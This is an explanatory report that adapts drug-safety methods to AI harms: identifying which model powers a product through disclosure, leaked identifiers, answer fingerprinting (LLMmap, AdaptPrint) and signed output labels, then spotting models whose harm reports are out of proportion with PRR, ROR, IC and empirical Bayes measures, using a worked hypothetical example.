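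The link between cases and a fault must stay provisional. Two chatbots may give the same wrong dose because they share a model, or because both vendors copied the same outdated leaflet into their databases. An analyst who merges the cases into a single incident too early may lose the details needed to tell which explanation is right. Keeping the cases separate also lets the analyst sort them by model version, which helps show when a fault began and whether an update ended it. The end date is less clear for downloaded copies, because a fix to the hosted model does not change them.

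## Finding out which model is inside a product

Pooling reports from different products requires knowing which products share a model. Drug regulators have a similar problem with biologics, which are medicines made from living cells. Batches of the same biologic can differ slightly, and so can the original product and biosimilars, which are later versions from other companies. A harm may therefore come from only one company's version or only one batch.

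Between 1998 and 2004, more patients in Europe developed a rare condition in which antibodies stop the body making red blood cells. The cause was a change in the manufacturing of Eprex, a brand of the anaemia drug epoetin alfa. According to *Biosimilars 101*, it took a long time to work out which drug was responsible, even though only three drugs of this type were on the market.

European law now calls for more detail in reports about biologics than in other reports. Article 102 of *Directive 2001/83/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2001), as amended in 2010, requires member states to take all appropriate measures to identify the product clearly, with due regard to its name and batch number.

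### What reports on biologics contain in practice

Klein, Scholl and colleagues (2015), in *Traceability of Biologics in The Netherlands*, examined 1,523 reports that the Dutch drug safety centre received between 2009 and 2014. They could trace the brand name in 76% of the reports but found a batch number in only 5%. Neither figure visibly improved after the new rules took effect in the Netherlands in January 2013. Two earlier studies, one of Italian reports and one of the EU-wide database, had found the brand in about 95% of cases but the batch number in only 9% and 21% respectively.

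The Dutch results varied a lot with who was reporting. Community pharmacists gave the brand in 96% of their reports, and hospital doctors and nurses in 68%. Hospital doctors and nurses sent 866 reports, more than half of the total, but gave a batch number in only 13. Hospital pharmacists gave one much more often, in 28 of 78 reports.

A survey of hospital pharmacists by Klein and colleagues helps to explain this. None of the 34 responding hospitals routinely entered batch numbers in its pharmacy system, its record of medicines given or its patient files. All 34 wrote them in a log of medicines prepared for individual patients, but only pharmacy staff could see it. Forty-one percent of the pharmacists did not know that reports should include a batch number, but when asked about the main obstacle, 19 of the 26 who answered said that the barcode on the package did not contain the batch number,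 so no system could record it automatically.

In Britain, brands were identifiable less often and batch numbers were available somewhat more often. In *The UK BIO-TRAC Study* (Klein, Hazell and colleagues, 2019), 38% of 6,108 electronic reports had an identifiable brand and 15% had a batch number. The share with a batch number fell from 54% for reactions within a day of treatment to less than 3% for reactions more than a year later.

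Reports of AI harms will probably have the same weakness. Few users have any reason to note the model version, and if the harm develops slowly, it may be too late to find out which version was used. The Dutch hospital logs also closely resemble an AI host's records, because both contain information that the people who write the reports cannot see.

Drug safety also has a partial example of one product sold under many brands. One company's synthetic version of the bone drug teriparatide went through 11 European approval procedures, each with its own brand name for different countries, and *Synthetic polypeptides using a biologic as a reference medicinal product* warns that this could delay the discovery of safety problems. The UK regulator's guidance, *Reporting suspected adverse drug reactions to vaccines and biological medicines*, says that reports very often name only "influenza vaccine",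 although more than ten brands are available each year. A report about "the AI chatbot on my phone" would likewise fail to identify the model.

### What companies have to disclose

The simplest way to learn which model a product uses is for the vendor to disclose it. The EU AI Act mostly requires companies to pass information down the supply chain. Under Article 53, the provider of a general-purpose model must give companies that build on it documentation about its abilities and limits, unless the model is open-source and not among the most powerful. A vendor will therefore normally know which model its product uses.

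Users learn much less. Article 50 requires companies to make sure people know they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious, but does not require them to name the model. Vendors of high-risk systems must describe in their technical documentation any pre-trained systems they took from other companies and how they changed them. Authorities can ask for this documentation, so an investigator who already suspected a product could find out which model it uses. But the public does not see the documentation, and vendors don't have to keep it until the high-risk rules take effect, in December 2027 at the earliest.

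The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) publishes a list of medical devices that use AI. On the list's page, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*, it said it would explore ways to "identify and tag" devices that incorporate foundation models. FDA Law Blog's *FDA's Latest Lists for Digital Health Technologies* dates the update to 10 July 2025. In November 2025, the FDA was still saying on the page that it would explore tagging.

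Even if FDA introduces the tags, they may not help much with pooling. Their stated purpose is to let patients and doctors recognise that a device contains a large language model, not to identify which one. FDA also compiles the list mainly by searching the devices' public summaries for AI terms, and it encourages manufacturers to mention language models there, so a tag would depend on what the manufacturer chose to write.

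There have also been very few devices to tag. By September 2026 FDA had authorised more than 1,500 devices with an AI component but none with generative AI, a government spokesperson told MedTech Dive. *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), by Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies through FDA review, reports that FDA cleared a device with a language model, made by UpDoc, in December 2025. Perhaps FDA does not count that device as generative AI, since Innolitics describes it as holding a conversation with the user while following a fixed protocol. The tags would not cover consumer chatbots, which are outside FDA's remit.

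FDA has since suggested a different approach, a voluntary "master file" in which a model provider would give the agency confidential information about a foundation model. A device maker could then refer to the file, with the provider's permission, when it applies for authorisation. This is one of the suggestions in *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper FDA published in August 2026. The paper is neither guidance nor a change of policy.

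Drug regulators already use such files. A lawyer quoted by MedTech Dive gives the example of a gel capsule maker that is willing to show its recipe to the FDA but not to the drug companies that buy its capsules. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) lists what a model's file could contain, including the model's architecture, its known failure modes, commitments about updates and whether audit logs are available.

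For monitoring, the most valuable part of the scheme might be a list it creates as a side effect. If 30 device makers refer to the same file, FDA has a list of 30 devices that share a model, and can check it when complaints arrive without publishing anything. The weakness is that the scheme is voluntary. FDA acknowledges that model developers have "limited incentive to disclose" (quoted by Innolitics) and asks what would make a file useful to them.

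### Discovery by accident

A technical trace can reveal which model a product uses. Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, offered a model called Composer 2 under its own brand. In March 2026, a model identifier revealed that Composer 2 was built on Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Cursor replied that most of the compute behind Composer 2 was its own.

Cursor's reply helps in judging how much credit the company deserves for the model, but is little help in judging the model's safety. Further training can remove a fault in the original model, leave it alone or add a new one, and the share of compute does not show which happened. An investigator looking into a fault in Kimi K2.5 would want to check Composer 2 whatever the share was.

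The case also shows that a model's correct name may not be enough. A report naming "Composer 2" would have been accurate, but a database would still have filed it separately from every report about Kimi K2.5. A useful record needs to include both the model's name and the model it was built from.

Accidents of this kind are a poor basis for routine monitoring. Someone has to notice the identifier and understand it, which is far more likely with a coding tool used by programmers than with a benefits office's chatbot. The vendor can also remove the identifier in its next update.

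### Comparing a product's answers with those of known models

An investigator can fingerprint a model without the vendor's help. Models tend to differ in the points they make, the order they make them in and the phrases they use. The investigator asks the product some questions and looks for the known model whose answers are most similar.

LLMmap (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese, 2024) is the best-known early method. It sends eight fixed questions, chosen because the answers vary between models but are consistent for any one model, and a trained neural network compares the answers with a library of known models. This works less well on a finished product. Many of the questions test how a model handles unsafe requests, so a product's filters may block them, and a shopping assistant may refuse anything that is not about shopping. *AdaptPrint* (Li, Zhang and Meng, 2026) checked LLMmap's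 questions against the instructions of 18 assistants, and a filter for off-topic questions rejected 133 of the 144 pairings.

AdaptPrint, which dates from August 2026, asks questions that suit the product. It works as follows:

1. **Write a question.** A separate language model writes a question on the product's subject. "Write a romantic poem" would be a bad choice, because one model gives a different poem each time. So would "Who won the Nobel Prize in Physics in 1921?", because all models give the same answer. A good question leads to one line of reasoning but leaves room for differences in wording, such as a product comparison with several fixed requirements.
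2. **Ask the product** and save its answer.
3. **Ask the candidates.** Each known model gets the same question, with a neutral system prompt and little randomness.
4. **Continue the answer.** The method cuts the product's answer at three places and gives the first part to each candidate, which writes the rest. It then compares this with what the product really wrote.
5. **Ask a follow-up.** The product and the candidates all receive the original question, the product's answer and a new question about it.
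6. **Add up the similarities.** The candidate with the highest total is the first guess.

Steps 4 and 5 are the new idea. A vendor's system prompt may be ten times as long as the user's question, so it can change the answer a great deal, and the investigator cannot see it. The product's answer reflects this hidden prompt, so giving that answer to the candidate models puts them in a similar situation. Li and colleagues tested the reasoning behind this on four small models, with 50 answers from each, and found that a model generally assigned the highest probability to text it had written.

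Each comparison combines meaning and wording in equal parts. For meaning, a program turns the two texts into lists of numbers and measures how closely the lists point in the same direction (cosine similarity). For wording, it breaks each text into short runs of consecutive words and calculates the Jaccard similarity:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

This is the number of runs that appear in both texts divided by the number that appear in either. A candidate's total is the unweighted sum of the scores from step 3, the best two of the three continuations in step 4, and step 5.

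Li and colleagues tested AdaptPrint in 216 trials, pairing each of 12 models with each of 18 system prompts for jobs such as medical diagnosis, event planning and database help. In each trial, AdaptPrint ranked 27 candidate models. Using three questions, it ranked the right model first in 80.6% of trials and in the top five in 92.1%. With only one question, it ranked the right model first in 56% to 66% of trials, depending on the question. The full procedure cost about four cents per product.

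On the same trials, LLMmap scored 36.6% and ZeroPrint, a newer method that uses programming questions, scored 48.1%. These figures are for libraries that record each model's answers under only one general system prompt. When Li and colleagues gave the older methods libraries built from many system prompts and cut the candidates to 12, ZeroPrint rose to 78.2% and AdaptPrint to 87.0%. Much of AdaptPrint's lead therefore comes from handling system prompts that the library doesn't cover. Outsiders normally face such prompts, though a regulator with time to build a large library might do nearly as well with ZeroPrint.

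Accuracy also depended on the model. AdaptPrint identified four of the 12 models correctly in every trial, but it identified Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5 correctly in fewer than ten of 18. MiMo tends to write long answers when unconstrained, and the Jaccard formula penalises length. Suppose a product's answer has 100 runs of words and the candidate's answer has 300, including 80 of those 100. The similarity is 80/320, or 25%, even though the candidate's answer includes most of the product's runs. A measure that ignores the extra length raised MiMo's result to 13 out of 18 but reduced overall accuracy to 32.4%.

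First guesses that are right four times in five are good enough for choosing which vendors to question. They are less suitable for a database of harms, where wrong model names would make the statistics less reliable. Evidence from real products is also limited. Li and colleagues tested only one, a public programming chatbot that already disclosed its model, and AdaptPrint correctly identified the model with two questions. The 18 system prompts were realistic, but a full product may also use retrieved documents, memory of earlier conversations and filters that rewrite answers.

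### When the vendor has the wrong name

Disclosure works only if the vendor knows which model it is using. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) investigated "shadow APIs", services that resell access to well-known models in countries where the provider does not offer it. These services often sell at a discount and do not document where their answers come from. It found 17 such services, which had been used in 187 academic papers.

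They tested eight models from each of three popular services in detail, for a total of 24 combinations. LLMmap's fingerprints did not match the advertised model in 11 of the 24. In another three, the name matched but the answers were unusually far from those of the official version. Two services sold a "GPT-5" whose answers looked more like GLM-4-9B, a small free model, and one sold a "GPT-4o-mini" that looked like Qwen2.5-7B. In other cases the substitute was a closely related model, such as the ordinary DeepSeek chat model in place of the version that reasons before it answers.

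To check these results, Zhang and colleagues set up six services of their own, three honest and three that secretly swapped the model. LLMmap judged them correctly 96% of the time. It wrongly flagged an honest service in 3% of tests and missed a swap in 5%. At a 3% false-alarm rate, fewer than one of the 24 combinations would be expected to fail by mistake, so error in the method is unlikely to explain 11 failures. The fingerprints are weaker evidence of which model was actually running, because a similar model or an altered copy could leave the same traces. They also do not show that anyone meant to deceive.

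LLMmap's 96% here and its 36.6% in the AdaptPrint trials come from different tasks. Zhang and colleagues needed to check a claimed name for a model behind an API, while Li and colleagues needed to pick the name from 27 candidates when a vendor's instructions were shaping the model's answers. Checking a claim is much easier, so asking vendors for the model's name is useful even if they may be wrong, because it gives outsiders a claim to test.

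All three services passed the fingerprint test for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but on a set of medical exam questions, their version got about 37% right, compared with 83.82% for Google's own. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the services ran the real model but limited how much it could reason before answering, to save money. If so, a report that named only Gemini 2.5 Flash would be accurate but misleading, so a record of the model needs to include its settings too.

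The audit counted research papers and open-source code, so it does not show how many commercial products run on shadow APIs. A vendor that bought access through one could unknowingly name the wrong model in a harm report.

### What defeats each method

Four common situations cause trouble, though not the same trouble for each method.

| Situation | Vendor's statement | Leaked identifier | Fingerprint |
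|---|---|---|---|
| The product switches between models | May list them all without saying which one answered | Covers only the request it came from | Names whichever model the test questions reached |
| The model changes without notice | Goes out of date | May stay the same if it is a general name | May miss a small change |
| The vendor has trained the model heavily | May give only the vendor's own name for it | May reveal the original | May point to the wrong model or to none |
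| The model is not on the list of candidates | Not affected | Not affected | Picks the nearest candidate, or "none" |

**Switching between models.** A product may send easy questions to a cheap model and hard ones to an expensive one. If the harmful answer came from the expensive model, a fingerprint made with easy questions will identify the cheap one instead. AdaptPrint assumes that the model stays the same during a test. Li and colleagues reduce the risk by asking only two questions in a row on the same topic, which a router is likely to send to the same model, but they have not tested products that switch. Outsiders may be able to see signs of switching in response times. In about a third of the comparisons in the shadow API audit, the shadow API's response times varied more than twice as much as the official API's, which could mean switching or just retries after errors.

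**Changes without notice.** A vendor can often request a model either by a dated version or by a general name, which the provider can switch to a newer version at any time. If the vendor uses the general name, its records look the same before and after the switch. FDA has asked how device makers could detect and respond to updates to other companies' models, and suggests contracts and technical controls, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). In 2024, Innolitics proposed one such control to FDA, a test repeated every night to see whether the results change.

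A statistical method called Model Equality Testing could do this by checking whether two samples of answers plausibly come from the same source. An investigator could compare this week's answers with last week's without knowing the model's name or having a list of candidates. The method detects large changes better than small ones, and Zhang and colleagues note that it can miss a change to a similar version of the same model. On the six test services, it missed 18.67% of the swaps. It also raised a false alarm in 4.67% of tests of services that had not swapped models. If that rate held for nightly tests, a vendor would have about 17 false alarms a year. A change to the vendor's system prompt would also set off an alarm.

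**Heavy training by the vendor.** Li and colleagues tested two fine-tuned versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, one for medicine and one for code and mathematics, at six levels of randomness each. AdaptPrint ranked the original model first in eight of the 12 trials and in its top five in 11. But both versions used LoRA, a light form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. The result may not hold for a model like Composer 2, whose vendor says its own training accounted for most of the computing.

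A method that always picks the most similar candidate will name a model even when the true one is not on the list. AdaptPrint can return "none of these" if the gap between the top two scores is below a threshold. A stricter threshold rejects more unlisted models but also discards more correct matches. The list of 27 candidates included no Kimi model, so AdaptPrint could not have used it to connect Composer 2 to Kimi K2.5. The best possible result would have been "none of these". The operator of such a system has to add new models as providers release them and keep collecting answers from old ones before providers withdraw them. Private models that a provider makes for one customer would never be on the list.

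### A label on every output

The Dutch pharmacists' answer to missing batch numbers was a barcode that contains them. The AI equivalent would be an identifier that software attaches to every output, giving the model and its exact version. If the product included this identifier whenever a user saved, shared or reported an answer, complaints would contain it too.

A model identifier attached to each answer would show which model wrote it, even when a product switches between models. An update would change the identifier, so investigators could see whether complaints began with a new version. If a vendor had heavily trained an existing model, the identifier could list both the vendor's model and the original, which would have connected Composer 2 to Kimi K2.5 from the start. The identifier would also help with harms that are slow to appear, because an old conversation would still show its model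 after the host had deleted its logs. The request identifier that many APIs return cannot do this alone, because it is useful only while somebody has the matching record.

The identifier would have to come from the provider, the company that runs the model, and the vendor would have to pass it on unchanged. A dishonest vendor could label any model's answers "GPT-5". Digital signatures would help. The provider would sign the identifier together with the answer, and anyone could check the signature, but only the provider could produce it. If the vendor edits the answer, the signature no longer matches the text the user sees, so the vendor would also need to keep the original.

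Downloaded models are harder to identify because the vendor runs them and writes the label itself. Zhang and colleagues point to secure hardware that can prove which model it is running. Most vendors would have little reason to pay for such hardware unless a customer or regulator insisted, so fingerprinting would remain useful for spot-checking these products' labels.

The label should also cover what the vendor controls. The Gemini example shows that settings can matter as much as the model's name, and so can the system prompt. The vendor could add its own version number for the whole configuration, which would show that the system prompt changed on a certain date without revealing the prompt itself.

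### Why vendors keep the model secret

Li and colleagues say vendors do not name their models because they want to upgrade freely, customise the service, and avoid attacks designed for a particular model. Vendors probably also worry that a customer who learns a product is mostly somebody else's model might ask why it costs more than the model, or buy directly from the model's provider.

Keeping the model secret provides some security, since attackers adapt jailbreaks to the model they face. But it gives limited protection against an attacker who can run a fingerprinting test for a few cents and try the five most likely models. Secrecy hinders users and doctors more, because they have no reason to run such a test. Vendors also want the flexibility to change models. This is a stronger objection to naming the model in the terms of service, which they would have to keep rewriting, than to an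 automatic label, which updates itself. Vendors can also have worse motives for secrecy, such as hiding their use of a model whose licence forbids commercial products.

The label could be a code that only a regulator or another trusted body can read, which would allow safety monitoring without telling the public which model a product uses. Each vendor would need a different code, because if all products on the same model shared one, a single vendor's disclosure would expose the others. The trusted body would hold the key linking the codes, so it could group complaints about 40 brands by model and version while keeping each vendor's choice of supplier confidential. Users could not check for themselves whether a fault reported in one product might affect another, so the trusted body would have to warn them.

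## Measuring whether one model's reports are out of proportion

Once reports carry a model's name, or a code that stands for it, an analyst can check whether a particular harm is reported unusually often for one model. The analyst can't tell from the number of reports alone, because a model with ten times as many users will collect more complaints of every kind. Drug regulators handle the same problem by comparing the fraction of one drug's reports that concern a particular harm with the same fraction for all other drugs. If the first fraction is much larger, they look into it.

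This method, called disproportionality analysis, uses only the reports, so an analyst can run it without knowing how much people used each product. That makes it attractive for AI, where companies mostly keep their usage figures private.

### The two-by-two table

A hypothetical database holds 10,000 reports about AI products. Twelve products from different vendors run on model M. Each has 50 reports, and in two of them the user says the product recommended a dangerous dose of a medicine. Products on all other models have 9,400 reports in total, 94 of them about dangerous doses.

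| | Dangerous dose | Any other harm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model M | *a* = 24 | *b* = 576 | 600 |
| All other models | *c* = 94 | *d* = 9,306 | 9,400 |
| Total | 118 | 9,882 | 10,000 |

The simplest measure is the proportional reporting ratio (PRR), which Evans, Waller and Davis (2001), in *Use of proportional reporting ratios (PRRs) for signal generation*, developed on the UK's Yellow Card database of suspected side effects:

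PRR = [*a* / (*a* + *b*)] ÷ [*c* / (*c* + *d*)]

Dangerous doses make up 4% of the reports about model M and 1% of the reports about other models, so the PRR is 4.0. Some of this could be luck, since it rests on 24 cases. To get an approximate 95% confidence interval, the analyst divides and multiplies the PRR by

exp(1.96 × √[1/*a* − 1/(*a* + *b*) + 1/*c* − 1/(*c* + *d*)])

Here that factor is 1.55, and the interval runs from 2.6 to 6.2. Most of the uncertainty comes from the term 1/*a*, so another 24 cases on model M would narrow the interval a lot, while another 10,000 reports about other models would barely change it.

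The reporting odds ratio (ROR) uses odds in place of shares. Model M has one dangerous-dose report for every 24 other reports, and the other models have one for every 99, so the ROR is 99/24, or about 4.1. The general formula is *ad*/*bc*. Multiplying and dividing the ROR by exp(1.96 × √[1/*a* + 1/*b* + 1/*c* + 1/*d*]) gives the interval, 2.6 to 6.5. Rothman, Lanes and Sacks (2004), in *The reporting odds ratio and its advantages over the proportional reporting ratio*, argued for using the ROR, which treats reports of other harms like the controls in a case-control study. The ROR and PRR are nearly equal when the harm makes up a small share of all reports, but they differ more when it is common. If a harm made up 60% of one model's reports and 30% of everyone else's, the PRR would be 2.0 and the ROR 3.5.

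Evans and colleagues counted a drug-reaction pair as a signal if it had at least three cases, a PRR of at least 2, and a chi-squared value of at least 4. Chi-squared measures how far the table's counts are from those expected if the model and the harm were unrelated. For each of the four cells, the analyst squares the difference between the actual and expected counts and divides by the expected count, then adds up the results. Chance alone produces a value of 4 or more a little under 5% of the time. Model M's value is about 44, so it easily meets the rule.

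None of the twelve products meets the criterion alone. Each has only two cases and a chi-squared value of 3.4 against the rest of the database, so a regulator who grouped reports by brand would find nothing to follow up.

### Shrinking ratios that rest on few reports

The ratio of actual to expected reports is unreliable when counts are small. The expected count for any model and harm is the model's total reports multiplied by the harm's total, divided by the size of the database. For model M and dangerous doses, this is 600 × 118 / 10,000, or about 7.1 reports, compared with the 24 received. But for a rarely used model and a rare harm, the expected count might be 0.01. A single report is then 100 times the expected number and may still be a coincidence, as openEBGM (2023), the documentation of a free software package for these calculations, explains.

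Large databases are full of such pairs. DuMouchel's *Bayesian data mining in large frequency tables* (1999) used an FDA table of 1,398 drugs and 952 adverse events. The counts added up to 4.9 million, yet most of the 1.3 million cells held a zero or a one. Ranking those cells by raw ratio would fill the top of the list with pairs that had a single report. The usual remedy is shrinkage, which pulls each ratio towards 1, strongly when there are few reports and hardly at all when there are many.

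One shrunken measure is the information component (IC). Bate and colleagues introduced it in the first Bayesian method for drug signals, according to Tan, Markatou and Chakraborty (2026), in *A Review of Statistical Methods for Spontaneous Reporting System Data Mining*. The simpler modern form builds on the shrinkage ratios of Norén, Hopstadius and Bate (2011), in *Shrinkage observed-to-expected ratios for robust and transparent large-scale pattern discovery*:

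IC = log<sub>2</sub>[(observed + 0.5) / (expected + 0.5)]

An IC of 0 means that reports arrived at the expected rate, 1 means twice that rate and 2 means four times. Adding one half to both the observed and expected counts pulls the fraction toward 1. With one report against an expected 0.01, the fraction falls from 100 to 1.5/0.51, or about 2.9. For model M it falls only from 3.4 to 3.2, and the IC is about 1.7.

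Analysts usually judge the IC by the lower end of its 95% interval. *A systemic pharmacovigilance assessment of ophthalmic atropine*, a study of an eye medicine, uses a common approximation for this limit, IC − 3.3/√*n* − 2/*n*<sup>1.5</sup>, where *n* is the observed count plus 0.5. The study treats a pair as a potential signal if the limit is above 0 and there are at least three reports. Model M's lower limit is 1.0, while a single product's is −1.4.

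The halves have a Bayesian meaning. Before looking at a pair's reports, the analyst assumes that its true ratio is probably near 1. This assumption is the prior, which the analyst then revises using the reports. Tan and colleagues show that one simple prior, a gamma distribution with both parameters at 0.5, gives exactly the 2.9 in the single-report case.

DuMouchel's method estimates the prior from the data, which is why statisticians call it empirical Bayes. It works like this:

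1. Calculate the expected count *E* for every pair in the table.
2. Assume that each observed count varies randomly (as a Poisson variable) around λ*E*, where λ is the pair's true ratio.
3. Assume that the λs across the whole table follow a mixture of two gamma distributions. One can describe the many ordinary pairs with λ near 1, and the other can describe the few with a high λ.
4. Find the five numbers that define this mixture by choosing the values that make the table's actual counts most probable.
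5. For each pair, combine the mixture with the pair's own count. The result is a range of plausible values for λ, each with a probability.

The empirical Bayes geometric mean (EBGM) is the centre of that range. To find it, the analyst averages log<sub>2</sub> λ over the range and raises 2 to the power of the result. Analysts also use EB05, the value that λ has a 95% probability of exceeding. They commonly flag a pair if EB05 is above 2, according to *A Nonparametric Bayesian Local-Global Model for Enhanced Adverse Event Signal Detection* (2025). The FDA uses an extension of this method that also handles combinations of products.

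The true EBGM can't be calculated for the invented database, because step 4 needs the counts for every model and every harm. Using the simple gamma prior instead of the fitted one can show roughly how the measure behaves.

| Measure | One product, 2 cases | Model M, 24 cases | Usual condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRR (95% interval) | 3.4 (0.9 to 13.5) | 4.0 (2.6 to 6.2) | At least 2 |
| Chi-squared | 3.4 | 44 | At least 4 |
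| ROR (95% interval) | 3.5 (0.8 to 14.7) | 4.1 (2.6 to 6.5) | Lower limit above 1 |
| IC (lower limit) | 1.2 (−1.4) | 1.7 (1.0) | Lower limit above 0 |
| Geometric mean with the simple prior (lower 5% point) | 1.9 (0.5) | 3.2 (2.2) | Lower 5% point above 2 |

The raw ratios for one product and for the model are fairly similar. Pooling mostly adds certainty, which changes every row except the PRR from failing to passing.

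DuMouchel's method has weaknesses that would matter in a new AI database. *An Old Look at Empirical Bayes* (2026) praises it for pooling information across thousands of cells, but warns that simple empirical Bayes understates uncertainty because it treats the estimated prior as exactly right. A young database with few reports would give a poor estimate of that prior. Tan and colleagues add that the method's two gamma distributions cope badly with an excess of zeros, which can arise when some pairs are impossible, such as a pill and an injection-site reaction, or a text-only model and a fake photograph. They recommend checking for excess zeros before using the method.

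The choice of measure probably matters less than the choice of threshold. The European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP) Module IX Addendum I* (2017) cites studies in which different measures performed about equally well once each had suitable thresholds. For an AI regulator starting out, the PRR with its confidence interval would be enough, and a vendor can check it by hand.

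### What a high ratio does not show

A PRR of 4.0 does not mean that model M's users are four times as likely to get a dangerous dose. Suppose M handled 60 million conversations in the period and the other models handled 100 million. M had 0.4 reported cases per million conversations, and the others had 0.94. M would then be safer, and its PRR would be high because its users report few other problems.

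The ratio can also change while the harm stays the same. If an outage led M's users to send 600 reports about lost work, dangerous doses would fall from 4% of M's reports to 2%, and the PRR would halve to 2.0. Disproportionality can find faults peculiar to one model, but it can hardly detect a model that is worse in every way. If a model doubled every kind of harm equally, the ratio for each would be about 1, because no harm would take up an unusual share of its reports.

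*Disproportionality Analysis of the Five Most Widespread Neurological Effects of COVID-19 Vaccines* explains that the method cannot estimate risk because the reports don't show how many people took the drug. The method also cannot establish cause. It is used to suggest hypotheses for better studies to test. However, the European Medicines Agency notes that the ratios correlate with the relative risks that epidemiologists later measure. For this reason, it argues against requiring a lower limit well above 1, which could miss real side effects that raise the risk only modestly.

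Model M's high ratio might have a cause other than the model, such as all twelve vendors having bought the same faulty table of doses. After finding a high ratio, the agency decides whether someone should read the reports in detail. For M, that person would spend a morning reading 24 reports to check whether they involve the same medicine and the same kind of mistake.

### Choosing the comparison group

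The bottom row of the table depends on which reports we choose to compare with M's, and a different choice can change the conclusion. Suppose that all twelve products on model M are health apps. The other models' 9,400 reports cover everything from coding tools to image generators, and most of those products never discuss medicines. Suppose also that 2,000 of the 9,400 reports are about health apps, and that these include 80 of the 94 dangerous doses. Dangerous doses then make up 4% of reports both for M and for the other health apps. The PRR is 1.0, with an interval from 0.6 to 1.6, so there is no longer a signal. The original PRR was 4.0 because people ask health apps about medicines more often than they ask most other products.

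Drug analysts face this problem when the patients taking a medicine share an illness that causes the supposed side effect. *Reducing the noise in signal detection of adverse drug reactions*, a pilot study of four drugs, tried comparing each drug only with others from the same therapeutic area. The AI equivalent would be to compare health apps only with other health apps. The European Medicines Agency prefers to calculate the measure separately within each group of reports, which consistently did better than combining the groups into one adjusted figure. Patient age and country of report were among the most useful ways to divide the data. But the benefit appeared in large international databases, and the agency warns that it may not appear in small ones. Model M's 24 cases are too few to divide by type of app, age and country.

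A narrow comparison can also hide a real fault. If an analyst compares Kimi K2.5 with other coding models, including its descendant Composer 2, reports of any fault the two share will count on both sides of the comparison, making K2.5's reports look less out of proportion. Analysts should exclude a model's known descendants from its comparison group.

*Age-stratified safety signal mining of ADHD medications in pediatric populations* shows how much the choice of comparison group can matter with real reports. It first compared several ADHD medicines with one another, and just over half of the reports in that pool were about methylphenidate. When the researchers used methylphenidate alone as the comparison, signals for the remaining medicines rose 4.8-fold. They also compared methylphenidate with all medicines given to children, and it still had no strong signal. Running the analysis against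 two or three comparison groups and publishing all the results is sensible, and takes almost no extra work once the data are in order.

The IC and EBGM have an extra problem when used for AI, because a few models may account for most reports. Both measures use an expected count that includes the model's own reports. Even if every report of a harm involved the same model, the ratio of its observed count to its expected count could not exceed the database total divided by the model's total. For a model with half of all reports, that limit is 2. Its IC could never exceed 1, and it would have almost no chance of meeting the rule that EB05 be above 2, however dangerous it was. The PRR and ROR leave the model's own reports out of the comparison and have no such limit, so they are the better choice for the most popular models.

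### How one product can hide another's fault

Reports about one product also change the results for all the others. Suppose a chatbot built on another model gives someone a dangerous dose, the story spreads, and 300 of that chatbot's users report the same thing. The bottom row of the table now has 9,700 reports, 394 of them about dangerous doses, or 4.1%. Model M still has 24 cases, but its PRR drops from 4.0 to 1.0, an effect analysts call masking.

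*Glucocorticoid-centered drug spectrum of non-jaw osteonecrosis* measured masking in FDA's database for a condition in which bone tissue dies. The researchers picked 34 negative controls, drugs they expected to have no link with the condition, so the ROR of each should have been around 1. The median was 0.16, because reports about a few other drugs, some of them the subject of lawsuits, had raised the background so far that the other drugs looked protective. Removing 383,790 reports about bone drugs and the HIV drugs in the lawsuits, which accounted for 58% of all cases, raised the median to 0.38. Removing another 188,025 reports about steroids raised it only to 0.44.

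Removing the dominant products helps, but may not restore a clean background. The negative controls show how far the background has shifted, and an AI database could have them too. A spelling checker, for example, should have no special link with dangerous doses. If a whole set of such products had ratios near 0.2, the analyst would know to distrust a ratio of 1 for model M.

The ADHD study cites a general finding that serious masking is uncommon in large databases and mainly affects rarely reported events. This finding is less reassuring for AI because a new database would be small, most specific harms would have few reports, and one or two famous chatbots would probably attract much of the publicity and many of the lawsuits. Analysts should therefore routinely repeat the calculation without the largest product.

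### False alarms from thousands of pairs

Screening is meant to catch harms that no one has thought of, so the analyst calculates the ratio for every pairing of model and harm, not just for model M and dangerous doses. With 40 models and 100 harms, there are 4,000 pairs. Even if the models did not differ, a rule that flags a pair whenever the lower end of the 95% interval for its ratio is above 1 would flag about 2.5% of them, or about 100 false alarms. If there were also 20 true faults and the rule caught them all, about five out of six flags would be false.

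Requiring a minimum number of cases removes many of these false alarms. In a database of 10,000 reports, 4,000 pairs average 2.5 reports each, so many would never reach three. The European Medicines Agency advises that anyone with too many false alarms should raise the required number of reports before the required ratio. It also filters results using a list of important medical events, so that reviewers focus on serious harms. If an AI regulator screened only for the 20 most serious of its 100 harms, it would test 800 pairs and expect about 20 false alarms.

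Statistical corrections are another way to limit false alarms. *A Real-World Pharmacovigilance Analysis of the Safety Profiles Associated with Anti-MRSA Agents* adds the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure to the three conditions of Evans and colleagues. The procedure aims to keep false alarms to a chosen share of all flags, such as 5%. The analyst sorts the pairs from smallest to largest *p*-value, the probability of getting a result at least that extreme by chance. With 4,000 pairs, the smallest *p*-value must be at most 0.05/4,000, the second smallest at most twice that, and so on. The analyst then flags every pair down to the last one that passes. Model M's *p*-value is around 4 in 100 billion, so it would pass easily, but a pair with five cases and a ratio of 3 might well fail.

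Tan and colleagues also describe a likelihood ratio test that covers all the harms for one model together. The analyst scores each harm by how much better the data fit a raised reporting rate than an ordinary one, and keeps the highest score. A computer then randomly assigns the model's 600 reports to harms thousands of times, with each harm's probability equal to its share of the whole database. If the highest score in these random assignments is rarely as high as the real one, the harm with the real highest score is a signal. Using the highest score from each random assignment accounts for the number of harms tested. None of these corrections accounts for rechecking the same data every month, which requires separate methods.

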